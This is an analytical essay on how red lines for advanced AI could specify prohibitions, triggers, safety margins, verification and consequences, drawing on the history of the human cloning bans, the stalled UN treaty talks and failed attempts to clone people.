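# Red lines for advanced AI: triggers, enforcement and the precedent of the human cloning ban

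## What a red line has to specify

A red line for artificial intelligence is a limit on building or using AI systems that governments or companies agree in advance and intend to keep, even when they would gain by crossing it. Campaigners for such limits have cited precedents from biomedicine, including human cloning. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched around the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, includes the non-binding UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005 in its evidence that states can reach such agreements. An earlier open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter argued that society had paused dangerous technologies before, and its footnote lists human cloning first among four examples.

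How far the human cloning ban supports the case for AI limits depends on the kind of limit. People have used "red line" for treaty clauses, companies' internal policies and numerical thresholds in regulations, which fail in different ways. Comparing them requires asking the same questions about each and knowing a little about how AI models are developed.

### How companies make and test a model

A company trains a model by having computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its answers. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic calculation. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far.

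Developers use capability tests to find out what a finished model can do, because nobody can simply read this off from its weights. The tests may be sets of questions, practical tasks, or sessions in which specialists try to get something dangerous out of the model. The results depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out the model's best performance. Too little effort gives a low score, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, relies on capability tests only where the elicitation is sufficient.

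Before a company releases a model, its staff can already use it, including to help design its successor. OpenAI's safety policy therefore requires safeguards for its most dangerous class of models during development, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed" (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

### The five parts

A red line has to specify five things. The prohibition is what the line forbids. The trigger is the observable fact that brings the consequence into force. The safety margin is the distance between the trigger and the point at which serious harm becomes possible. Verification is how outsiders establish whether a party is complying. The consequence is what happens to a party that crosses the line, or what stops it from crossing.

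A rule might forbid companies from releasing any model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the drafters leave out the trigger, companies and regulators will argue over what "able" means. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds this fault in thresholds based on "meaningful uplift" to weapon makers, a phrase that identifies the right worry but gives an enforcer nothing to measure. If the drafters supply a test but no safety margin, the test may turn positive only once the model is dangerous, when staff are already using it and a thief may already have copied it. Without verification, the only people who know the result are those who would lose money by reporting it. Without a consequence, a company could respond to a positive result with only a press statement. The drafters also need to define more carefully what the rule forbids,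 because it covers only release, and a company could build the model and use it internally for a year without breaking the rule.

The 2023 letter had some of these parts. Its signatories called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". They asked that the pause be "public and verifiable", and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. They did not say how to measure whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4, or how to check that laboratories had paused.

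### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is an act, such as placing a cloned embryo in a womb or, in an example from the Global Call, letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

A trigger can also be a behaviour of the system itself. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes this from a ban on a use, which binds the people who deploy a system. A ban on a behaviour binds the designers, who must build the system to refuse even when a user insists. One red line the essay suggests is self-replication, where a system copies itself without human approval. Gene therapy has a close counterpart in the viruses doctors use to deliver genes. Manufacturers disable these viruses from reproducing, and a batch does not go to patients if testers find a virus in it that has regained the ability to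 copy itself.

Capability triggers depend on what a system can do under test, even if it has never done it in real use. If a model reaches the level that OpenAI's policy calls Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such company policies as conditional protocols. They allow a model to reach the capability but forbid going ahead without the safeguards. In biology, reviewers of "dual-use research of concern" look for experiments likely to make a pathogen more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. Jackson and colleagues regard that framework as the most technically mature attempt in the life sciences to govern dangerous capabilities by threshold.

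Regulators can instead monitor an input. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and therefore puts extra duties on its developer. American rules on dangerous toxins similarly require a laboratory to register once it holds more than a set quantity.

Other industries often write the limit as an estimate of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Its template for AI would cap, in percentage points, any increase in the chance that criminals use a system to do a given amount of economic damage. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*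 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration combines the likelihood that a medical device malfunctions, the likelihood that the malfunction harms the patient, and the number of patients exposed.

An incident can also be a trigger. American regulators halted gene-therapy trials at the University of Pennsylvania in 2000, after a volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in one of them. For AI, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, has companies reassess their safety policies when a serious incident or a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable.

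These triggers differ in how far the thing an inspector observes lies from the thing anyone fears.

| Trigger | What it measures directly | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Act or use | Whether someone did the forbidden thing | Often nothing, since the act is itself the harm or one step from it |
| Behaviour of the system | What the system did while someone was watching | What it will do in conditions nobody tried |
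| Tested capability | Performance on chosen tasks, at a given level of tester effort | Harm that people could do with the model, or that it could do by itself |
| Input, such as compute | The size of the training run | Capability, and through capability, harm |
| Estimate of risk | Experts' judgements and past data, run through a risk model | The probability and size of the harm itself |
| Incident | Harm, or a near miss, that has already occurred | Further harm from the same cause |

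### Precision against relevance

A good trigger should lead different evaluators with the same resources to the same verdict, as Raman and colleagues require. It should also track the danger. These two requirements hardly conflict for acts such as a cloned pregnancy, because the observable event is the forbidden one, but they conflict badly for most of what people fear from frontier models.

Koessler and colleagues rate compute the easiest of their three measures to take, and a developer can forecast it early, but they call it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. A fixed compute threshold also covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European chapter had assumed its duties would fall on five to fifteen companies. When it was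 published, they warned that the threshold might soon stop singling out the most advanced models, and urged the Commission to update it or consider measures other than compute.

The same threshold can also cover too few models, because a model's performance depends partly on how much computing it uses while answering, a stage engineers call inference. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the European threshold, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it were given ten thousand times the usual inference. He cautions that gains from extra inference tend to level off, and that a model of GPT-4's generation might waste most of such an increase. Still, the compute regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares attach no duty to inference. The paper also lists other ways to stay under a training threshold, including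 fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

Broad triggers have the opposite problem. The OECD site's essay uses the example of a ban on "power-seeking" by AI systems, which is a central fear of many researchers. Its scope is unclear, since it might or might not cover a persuasive answer, or a system that acquires more computing power to finish a harmless task its user set. The essay proposes defining conduct that is clearly acceptable and conduct that is clearly not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. Self-replication is easier to define because it consists of identifiable actions. But it is probably a poorer guide to the danger, because a system could do a great deal of harm without copying itself.

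Risk estimates are in theory the most direct measure of the danger, but they are also the easiest to dispute. Koessler and colleagues consider them too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, and point out that a company facing a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Capability tests fall in between. They are easier to carry out than risk estimates, but Jackson and colleagues object that they show only whether a model has an ability, not how likely anyone is to do harm with it. That likelihood also depends on who has access and how well defended the targets are.

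Koessler and colleagues would use compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and capability tests to trigger the safeguards or the halt. Estimates of risk would help decide where to set the capability threshold. This seems the best arrangement available, but it relies nearly entirely on the capability test, so it fails if that test is vague. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends setting the threshold while designing the test, so that nothing is left to debate once the results are in, when a developer will have a commercial interest in the outcome.

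### How much margin

The margin is the part drafters most often leave without a number. The European chapter requires a margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around, but its size need only be "appropriate". Raman and colleagues are more specific about models whose weights anyone can download, which no developer can recall. They suggest setting the threshold for these models at perhaps half the level of a human expert.

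A sum shows whether half is enough. The figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose that some dangerous capability doubles every 4 months, that tests may understate it by a factor of 2, and that 8 months pass between a model reaching the trigger and development actually stopping. Those 8 months include the wait for the next round of tests, the argument over the result, and the time it takes to carry out an order. Then:

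trigger = dangerous level ÷ (test error × 2^(time to halt ÷ doubling time))

The level doubles twice in the eight months a halt needs to take effect, which is a factor of 4. The test can also understate the level by a factor of 2, so the trigger must be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. When the test reads one eighth, the true level may already be one quarter. It would then reach one half after four months and the dangerous level after eight, just as the halt takes effect, leaving no margin.

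If the halt takes 4 months, capability doubles only once in that time, and the trigger can rise to one quarter of the dangerous level. A company that wants a higher limit can therefore offer faster and more open checking in exchange. The growth rate matters even more than the test error, because it is in the exponent. With the 8-month halt, tests that understate capability by a factor of 4 instead of 2 would lower the trigger from one eighth to one sixteenth, whereas a capability that doubles every 2 months instead of every 4 would lower it to one thirty-second. On the original figures, a threshold at half the dangerous level covers the test error but leaves no time to stop.

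*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a similar race, with risk in place of capability. Its hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month. In the paper's simulation, the risk passes the acceptable limit three months after someone finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats the model's safeguards. The developer would therefore have two months to spare, while a regulator who needed six months to act would be three months late.

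A safety margin can stop development that would have been harmless. If the tests in the first example were accurate, the 8-month halt would stop development at half the dangerous level, and the developer would have given up a further harmless doubling. The calculation also assumes a scale on which one eighth of the dangerous level can be measured. Task length or the number of software flaws found might provide such a scale, but "meaningful uplift" does not. Testers also need tasks well below the dangerous level, or they can't tell when a model has reached the trigger.

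## How the ban on human cloning was written, 1997 to 2005

Governments wrote the ban on human cloning in response to Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The Roslin Institute, an animal research centre near Edinburgh, announced her birth in February 1997. Within nine months UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a text against cloning people, and within eleven months a binding European treaty was open for signature. The UN itself then tried for more than three years to write a worldwide treaty, but failed.

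### What the Dolly experiment showed

Nearly every cell in an animal's body holds the animal's full set of genes in its nucleus, though a specialised cell uses only some of them. Before Dolly, biologists generally assumed that an adult cell's specialisation was permanent, so the nucleus of an udder cell could never direct the growth of a whole animal. Nuclear transfer tests this assumption by moving the nucleus of a specialised cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed.

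*Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) describes how the team cloned a sheep from an adult's cell. They grew udder cells from a six-year-old Finn Dorset ewe, then starved them for five days to stop them dividing, which the team believed made a nucleus easier to reset. They collected unfertilised eggs from Scottish Blackface ewes and removed the nuclear genes from each. Electrical pulses fused an udder cell with an emptied egg and started the egg developing, as a sperm normally would. The reconstructed embryos spent six days in the tied-off oviducts of sheep, then the team moved the survivors into the wombs of other ewes.

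The team fused 277 eggs with udder cells, and 29 grew into embryos fit to transfer. These went to 13 ewes, one of which became pregnant and bore a single lamb, a success rate of about 0.4% per fused egg. The paper also reports cloning from fetal and embryonic cells. Across all three cell types, 62% of the fetuses seen on the first scans died before birth, compared with an estimated 6% after natural mating. A person who saw nothing wrong with cloning in principle could still oppose trying it on women and children because of these losses.

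Wilmut and colleagues concluded that the udder cell's genes had undergone no irreversible change, although they could not rule out that the cell was a rare, less specialised stem cell. Scientists had already cloned sheep from embryos' cells. Scientists in Cambridge cloned one in 1984, according to the University of Edinburgh's *The Life of Dolly*, and Roslin produced two more in 1995. But Dolly was a copy of an adult sheep, which made it easy to imagine copying an adult human in the same way.

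But she was not an exact copy. Cells have a few genes outside the nucleus, in structures called mitochondria, and a clone gets nearly all of these genes from the egg. A law against making "genetically identical" people might therefore not have covered nuclear transfer.

### Two early texts, one unanimous and one binding

The first text was UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights*, which its member states adopted unanimously on 11 November 1997. Article 11 lists reproductive cloning (creating a child with the same nuclear genes as another person) as an example of practices "contrary to human dignity" that "shall not be permitted". The United States was not then a member of UNESCO, but the UN General Assembly endorsed the declaration without a vote a year later.

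The declaration's introduction describes a "moral commitment" by states and leaves them to put it into practice. The declaration has only one of the five parts of a red line, the prohibition. It does not define reproductive cloning or attach any penalty to it, and its closest provision to verification is a request that governments keep UNESCO's Director-General informed of what they have done.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, went further with its *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998), which prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another", living or dead. The word "seeking" sets the trigger at the attempt, so a doctor who tries and fails has still broken the rule. The Irish Times reported the Council's claim that the protocol was the first and only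 legally binding international text on the subject.

Two people count as genetically identical under the Protocol if they share "the same nuclear gene set". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) explains the wording. "Nuclear" excludes mitochondrial genes from the comparison, which closes the gap that Dolly had exposed. "Gene set" allows for the small mutations that even natural identical twins pick up as they develop, so one changed gene does not exempt a clone from the ban. The definition also covers embryo splitting, in which a doctor divides an early embryo to make twins, but not fertility drugs that happen to produce twins.

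The drafters deliberately left the definition of "human being" to each country's law, which let governments with opposite views of the embryo sign the same text. A government that regards an embryo as a human being can read the Protocol as a ban on cloned embryos of any kind. The Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean someone who has been born.

The Protocol comes close to being a red line in the strict sense, because it rules out the exceptions that its parent treaty, the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, allows for reasons such as public safety. But a state can still leave the Protocol with about three months' notice. There are also no inspectors, and each country has to find and punish its own offenders.

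The Protocol needed five ratifications to come into force. It received the fifth in November 2000 and took effect the following March. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* listed 24 ratifications in August 2026. Nine other states, including France and Italy, had signed but not ratified, and Britain and Germany had done neither. Both countries outlaw reproductive cloning but have objections to the parent Convention, which a state must join before it can ratify the Protocol. The Convention forbids creating embryos for research, which British law permits under licence. German critics thought the Convention too lax about research on people unable to consent.

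### Why the United Nations could not agree on a treaty

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty to ban only reproductive cloning. They kept it narrow because hardly any government wanted to defend cloning babies, while governments disagreed sharply about research cloning. In research cloning, scientists make a cloned embryo, grow it for a few days and take stem cells from it, with no pregnancy intended. They hoped to produce tissue that matched a patient's genes. Taking the cells destroys the embryo, so opponents saw it as creating a human life in order to end it.

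A second group of states, including the United States, Spain and Costa Rica, demanded a treaty against both making cloned embryos and implanting them. They did not see a ban on implantation alone as partial progress, because it would leave a laboratory nothing to do with cloned embryos except freeze or destroy them. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* reports that American critics called such laws "clone-and-kill", and quotes the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender's objection that they create "a class of human beings whose destruction is mandated by law". Supporters of the broad ban also had a practical argument, which is more convincing than the first if one does not share their view of embryos. Once laboratories have legally made cloned embryos, starting a pregnancy takes only a short procedure in a private clinic, which is hard to police.

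The talks took place in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. In 2002 the committee agreed, without a vote, to carry the matter over to the next year. By November 2003 it had two rival drafts, and Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the subject for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. A further 17 states were absent, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003), an account by an American campaign group.

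Belgium, speaking for the sponsors of the narrower draft, supported the delay. According to the United Nations minutes, its delegate said that a treaty meant for every country had to rest on general consensus, and that a vote to wait implied no view of either text. The delay also let the sponsors avoid a vote they might well have lost, judging by the majorities of 2005.

In December 2003 the full Assembly cut the two-year deferral short by putting the subject back on the agenda for 2004, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Decides to Include Item on Reproductive Cloning in Its Agenda*. The same deadlock returned, and in November 2004 the committee avoided "a divisive vote" by giving up on a treaty and aiming for a declaration, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Text Calls for Further Discussions on Human Cloning*.

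Even the declaration divided member states. The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) reports that the committee approved the text in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions. On 8 March the Assembly adopted it by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) adds that 36 states were absent, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted in favour. Germany voted for the declaration, while France, its partner in the original proposal, voted against it.

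The declaration asks states to outlaw all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", in which case the sentence calls for a ban on research cloning too. It can also mean "to the extent that", which would let a government allow research cloning if it sees nothing undignified in it. The ambiguity matters less than it would in a treaty because the declaration is not binding. The New Atlantis writes that 84 countries "ratified" it, but they only voted for it, and declarations do not require ratification.

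The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the UN declaration, which is the weakest evidence among the three international texts that states can agree on such limits. UNESCO's text was adopted unanimously and the Council of Europe's had legal force. The UN declaration had neither unanimity nor legal force, and governments turned to it because they could not agree.

The two sides could not agree on a treaty because each preferred having none to accepting the other's version. Supporters of the broad ban thought a narrow treaty would make research cloning respectable and weaken the public alarm that might have stopped it. Supporters of the narrow ban objected that a broad treaty would condemn research they meant to permit. The negotiations therefore produced no treaty, even though almost every delegate opposed cloning babies. Both sides also lost little by waiting, because nobody yet knew how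 to clone a person and many countries were passing their own laws.

The US Congress deadlocked over the same issue as the UN even though it needs only majorities, so the UN's preference for consensus can't fully explain the failure there. The New Atlantis traces the votes. In 2001 the House of Representatives passed a ban on all human cloning by 265 to 162, and it passed the bill again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on either. In 2007 a bill against reproductive cloning alone failed in the House by 204 to 213. A treaty on AI could fail in much the same way. Governments might all accept a rule against AI systems that copy themselves without permission, yet fail to adopt it because some refused to sign unless the treaty also restricted research that others valued.

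### A British statute that described the wrong method

As the UN talks began, Britain discovered that its own law might not cover cloning. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and the licensing authority would not license reproductive cloning. But the Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Parliament had considered cloning and banned the method it had heard of, which was replacing the nucleus of a cell taken from an embryo. The Roslin team instead replaced the nucleus of an egg, a procedure that involves no fertilisation.

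The Pro-Life Alliance, a group opposed to embryo research, took the government to court over this gap. It wanted a ruling that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, which would have left the authority unable to license research cloning and forced Parliament to debate the subject again. The High Court agreed with the group on 15 November 2001. The ruling also meant that no statute stopped anyone in Britain from putting a cloned embryo into a woman's womb.

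Ministers introduced a bill within a week, and the Human Reproductive Cloning Act became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment. The Act made it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The Court of Appeal overturned the High Court's ruling the following January, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld that decision in March 2003. Lord Bingham reasoned that Parliament had meant to regulate every live human embryo outside the body, but in 1990 knew of only one way to create them. In his reading, the words about fertilisation specified when protection begins, not how the embryo had to be made.

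The original Act had therefore covered cloning all along, but it took 16 months and three courts to establish this. The outcome depended on judges looking past the Act's wording to its purpose, which a company or scientist facing prosecution would certainly have contested. The gap did no harm because nobody was ready to exploit it. In terms of the earlier calculation, repairing the law took nineteen days, which is very fast for a legislature, and the technology needed much longer than that to reach the dangerous point. A regulator of AI could not count on having that much time.

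The emergency Act also failed to cover embryo splitting, because a split embryo begins with fertilisation. A clinic could have implanted one twin, frozen the other and implanted it years later without committing the new offence, although it would still have needed a licence. In 2008 Parliament repealed the Act and instead specified what was allowed. Clinics may now place in a woman only a "permitted embryo", which the law defines as one made from an ordinary egg and sperm, with unaltered genes. Any new technique is therefore forbidden until Parliament permits it, as it did in 2015 for a treatment that replaces faulty mitochondria. Drafters of such a rule don't have to predict what scientists will invent, but the rule also blocks harmless inventions until the legislature finds time to approve them.

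### Defining the offence by its result

American bills have nearly always defined human cloning as a procedure. Representative Andy Harris's 2013 bill, which The New Atlantis treats as typical, defines it as putting the nuclear material of a body cell into an egg whose nucleus has been removed or inactivated. Canada's 2004 law instead forbids creating a human clone "by using any technique", and defines a clone as an embryo that contains a full double set of chromosomes from a single person, fetus or embryo.

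By about 2010 the difference had begun to matter, because biologists could turn an ordinary skin cell into something like an embryonic stem cell without using an egg. If they could ever grow such a cell into a child, they would have cloned someone without nuclear transfer. Bernard Lo, who chaired a working group on research standards for California's stem cell programme, and his co-authors proposed a rule to cover this. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Cellular reprogramming and bans on reproductive cloning*, the rule would forbid implanting in a human or animal womb any entity able to develop into a complete organism that is "nearly identical genetically" to a person who exists or has existed.

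The word "nearly" causes little trouble here, though in most fields it would make a red line too vague to enforce. A clone differs from the original by scattered mutations, while full siblings share on average only half of the variants in which people differ. A court could put the cut-off almost anywhere in between. The word also prevents a cloner from evading the ban by editing a few genes first, which would be possible if the ban required strict identity.

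The table compares the scope of the texts. All of them cover the basic case, a cloned embryo made by the Dolly method and placed in a womb.

| Text | Cloned embryo that stays in the laboratory | Split embryo, implanted after its twin's birth | Clone made without an egg, then implanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Protocol, 1998 | Depends on each country's definition of "human being" | Covered | Covered |
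| British emergency Act, 2001 (repealed) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Canadian Act, 2004 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Harris bill, 2013 (never passed) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Proposal by Lo and co-authors | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

A threshold set in training compute has the same weakness as the Harris bill, since it describes one method and developers can reach the same result by others. Lawmakers could instead define the rule by the result, as Canada did, but this would be harder for AI. It worked for cloning partly because two tissue samples are enough to establish whether one person is a clone of another, and no test of an AI model's capabilities is nearly as conclusive.

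Lo and his co-authors also wanted the ban to stay until there was persuasive evidence that cloning was safe and society had agreed to allow it. They took no position on whether cloning would be acceptable if it became safe, but argued that it should not become legal "simply because a ban was not renewed". Senator Dianne Feinstein's 1998 bill would have allowed this, since it would have expired after ten years unless Congress acted.

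### National laws

The UN declaration is not binding and the European Protocol has two dozen parties, so prohibition depends mainly on national law. The Center for Genetics and Society put the number of countries with a ban on reproductive cloning at "some five dozen", a count well over a decade old. According to The New Atlantis, more than thirty countries had banned every form of human cloning by 2005. Other countries have since passed bans, including China, which made implanting a cloned embryo a crime in 2021.

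Most of these laws carry prison terms. The maximum is ten years in Britain, Canada and Japan, and fifteen in Australia. Germany's Embryo Protection Act, which banned cloning in 1990, well before Dolly, sets it at five years, and France's 2004 bioethics law sets it at thirty. Even five years in prison would ruin a doctor's career. The penalties in the early American bills were more uneven. The first bill, introduced days after the Dolly announcement, proposed a civil penalty of at most $5,000, which a rich client could easily have paid. Feinstein's bill would have set a fine of $1 million.

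The United States still has no federal statute against human cloning. Federal money cannot pay for it, but that restriction does not apply to a private clinic. When The New Atlantis surveyed the states in the mid-2010s, seven banned all human cloning, ten banned only reproductive cloning, and more than half had no law on the subject. One of the states without a law was Oregon, where scientists had made cloned human embryos and taken stem cells from them in 2013.

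The remaining federal barrier is the Food and Drug Administration's claim, made in a 1998 letter, that existing law already gave it jurisdiction over attempts to clone a child. The letter said that anyone who wanted to try would have to apply for permission, which the agency would refuse because of "major unresolved safety questions". The agency sent the letter only to the review boards that oversee research at universities and medical centres, and The New Atlantis found no follow-up action. No court has tested the claim against someone who tried to clone a child. The agency's objection is also narrower than the one in the international texts, which rest on human dignity, because an applicant could fully answer it by showing that cloning was safe.

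## Why no cloned birth has been confirmed, and what that implies for AI

Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. At least one doctor has probably tried to make one, and nobody anywhere is known to have been prosecuted for such an attempt. Nobody could clone a monkey from a body cell until 2018, few people wanted to be cloned, and the scientists with the necessary skill wanted to use it for other work. These facts may also help explain why no cloned birth has been confirmed, though campaigners who cite cloning as a precedent for AI tend to credit the ban.

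### The people who claimed success

Severino Antinori, a fertility doctor in Rome, and Panayiotis Zavos, a fertility specialist with clinics in Kentucky and Cyprus, joined forces in 2001 to clone a child. They claimed to have 200 couples waiting, according to *Baby-clone idea called 'hype'*. In April 2002 Antinori reportedly told a conference in the United Arab Emirates that a patient was eight weeks pregnant with a clone. A month later his staff spoke of three such pregnancies, according to *Italy's Antinori says he's cloned three people* (Lyman, 2002). Antinori offered no evidence, and Zavos, who had by then broken with him, said that as far as he knew the first claim was untrue.

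Italian authorities began disciplinary action against Antinori in August 2001, before he claimed any pregnancy. He pointed out that Italy had no law against cloning, and the lower house of parliament then backed a ban, according to *Italy moves to block human cloning*, a notice from CORDIS, the European Union's research news service.

The best-known claim came from Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlians, a sect whose members believe that extraterrestrials created humanity. In December 2002 its head, Brigitte Boisselier, announced the birth of a girl called Eve, supposedly the clone of her American mother. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Human Clone Is Born, Company Claims*, Boisselier said that Clonaid had implanted cloned embryos in ten women, of whom five had miscarried within three weeks, one had given birth to Eve and four were still pregnant. That success rate would have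 been far higher than the Dolly team's, which was one pregnancy in 13 ewes.

Boisselier agreed to DNA tests and then called them off. She said the parents feared losing the child because a Florida lawyer, Bernard Siegel, had asked a court to appoint a guardian for her. The journalist overseeing the tests suspended his work and said the claim could be a hoax, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Clone’ parents suspend DNA tests on baby*. Reuters' *USA* (2003) reports that Boisselier then testified under oath in court that the child, Eve, existed, was in Israel and had never been in the United States. She said she had seen the girl only on video. The judge was sceptical, but he dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

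The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran into the same difficulty. In March 2001 it wrote to Boisselier and Zavos, warning that cloning a person without its permission could lead to enforcement action. *Legal Barriers to Human Cloning May Not Hold Up* (Weiss, 2001) reported that both said the agency was bluffing, and that many legal scholars also doubted its authority. FDA officials nevertheless inspected a laboratory Boisselier had set up, and she agreed not to attempt cloning until the legal position was clear, according to a notice from Hamilton College (2001), where she had taught chemistry. So the agency did more to back up its 1998 letter than The New Atlantis found. But when Clonaid announced Eve's birth, an FDA spokesman said the agency would have jurisdiction only if part of the work had taken place in the United States (Greenhouse, 2002). Boisselier would not say where the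 work had been done.

Zavos's later claim is harder to dismiss. He said he had cloned 14 human embryos and transferred 11 of them to four women, none of whom had a viable pregnancy. *Fertility expert* (Connor, 2009) reports that the documentary maker Peter Williams filmed the cloning and vouched for it. The laboratory was secret and probably in a Middle Eastern country with no cloning ban. Zavos never published the work in a scientific journal, so other scientists could not check it. But Scientific American's *Doctor attempts to clone people* reports that experts thought he could make cloned embryos.

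If Zavos's account is true, he crossed the red line four times, and the lack of a confirmed birth reflects failed attempts as well as restraint. The European Protocol counts failed attempts as breaches, although it binds only the countries that have ratified it.

### What laboratories have managed to clone

Better-equipped scientists were cloning human embryos for stem cells. In 2013 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University became the first to produce stem cells this way, after a South Korean researcher's claims of 2004 and 2005 proved fabricated. Scientific American's *Patient-Specific Human Embryonic Stem Cells Created by Cloning* reports that the team practiced on more than 1,000 monkey eggs. The team then needed 15 human eggs from one donor to produce one line of stem cells, and only five from another donor to produce a second. Two more teams succeeded in 2014,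 one using cells from men aged 35 and 75, according to Scientific American's *Stem Cells Made from Cloned Human Embryos*.

Supporters of a broad UN treaty had feared that such embryos would be implanted in a womb, but there is no sign that any of these were. A clinic that tried would also have been unlikely to succeed. Pacific Standard's *Dolly the Human* reports that the biologist Rudolf Jaenisch expected most would die at birth. Mitalipov's results with monkeys were even worse. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action*, written by opponents of cloning, reports that his team transferred 67 cloned rhesus embryos to ten females. Five became pregnant, but only one fetus developed a heartbeat, and that pregnancy ended about halfway to term.

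In 2018 the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai produced the first primates cloned by the Dolly method, two long-tailed macaques. Its scientists treated the reconstructed eggs to remove some of the chemical marks that keep a body cell specialised. The table gives the results of this experiment and later ones. The 2018 figures come from Science News, *Baby macaques are the first primates to be cloned like Dolly* (2018); the 2019 figures from Liu, Cai and colleagues, *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2019); and the figures for rhesus monkeys, a related species, from Liao, Zhang and colleagues, *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (2024).

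| Experiment | Surrogates | Pregnancies | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques from fetal cells, 2018 | 21 | 6 | 2, both healthy |
| Long-tailed macaques from adult cells, 2018 | 42 | 22 | 2, neither of which lived long |
| Long-tailed macaques from a gene-edited monkey, 2019 | 65 | 16 | 5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, standard method, 2024 | 96 | 22 | 1, which died within 23 hours |
| Rhesus monkeys, modified method, 2024 | 7 | 2 | 1, healthy |

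Each birth used many embryos. Liao and colleagues put the live-birth rate of the 2018 work at 2.5%, which implies about 80 embryos for its two healthy births. The 2019 team transferred 325 embryos for its five births, and the standard method used 484 for one short-lived rhesus infant.

Liao and colleagues traced many of the losses to the placenta, which was overgrown and calcified in the clones. They therefore took the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which become the body, and put them into an ordinary fertilised embryo whose own inner cells they had removed. The fertilised embryo supplied the outer layer, from which most of the placenta grows. They made 113 cloned embryos, transferred 11 of the composites and got one healthy male, who was over two years old when they wrote the paper. One success is too few to estimate a success rate. The procedure would also have raised a legal question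 under the British emergency Act of 2001, which covered embryos created "otherwise than by fertilisation", because part of each composite comes from a fertilised egg.

### Why nobody has succeeded

Low success rates are enough to explain the record before 2018. Suppose that Zavos had been able to use the 2019 macaque method, which produced live births from about 1.5% of transferred embryos, and that it worked equally well in women. With 11 embryos, and treating each as an independent try:

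chance of at least one birth = 1 − (1 − 0.015)¹¹ ≈ 15%

He would probably have failed even with a technique invented a decade later. For a 50% chance of success, he would have needed about 46 embryos, or ten women at the macaque team's rate of five embryos each. Most of those women would have undergone the procedure without success. In *First monkeys, and then us?*, Darnovsky (2018) names the failure to clone other primates as one reason the public controversy faded after the early 2000s.

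The years since 2018 are more informative. A rich client could presumably find ten paid surrogates, yet nobody has announced an attempt with the newer methods. The other explanations must therefore account for more of the absence of confirmed births in this period.

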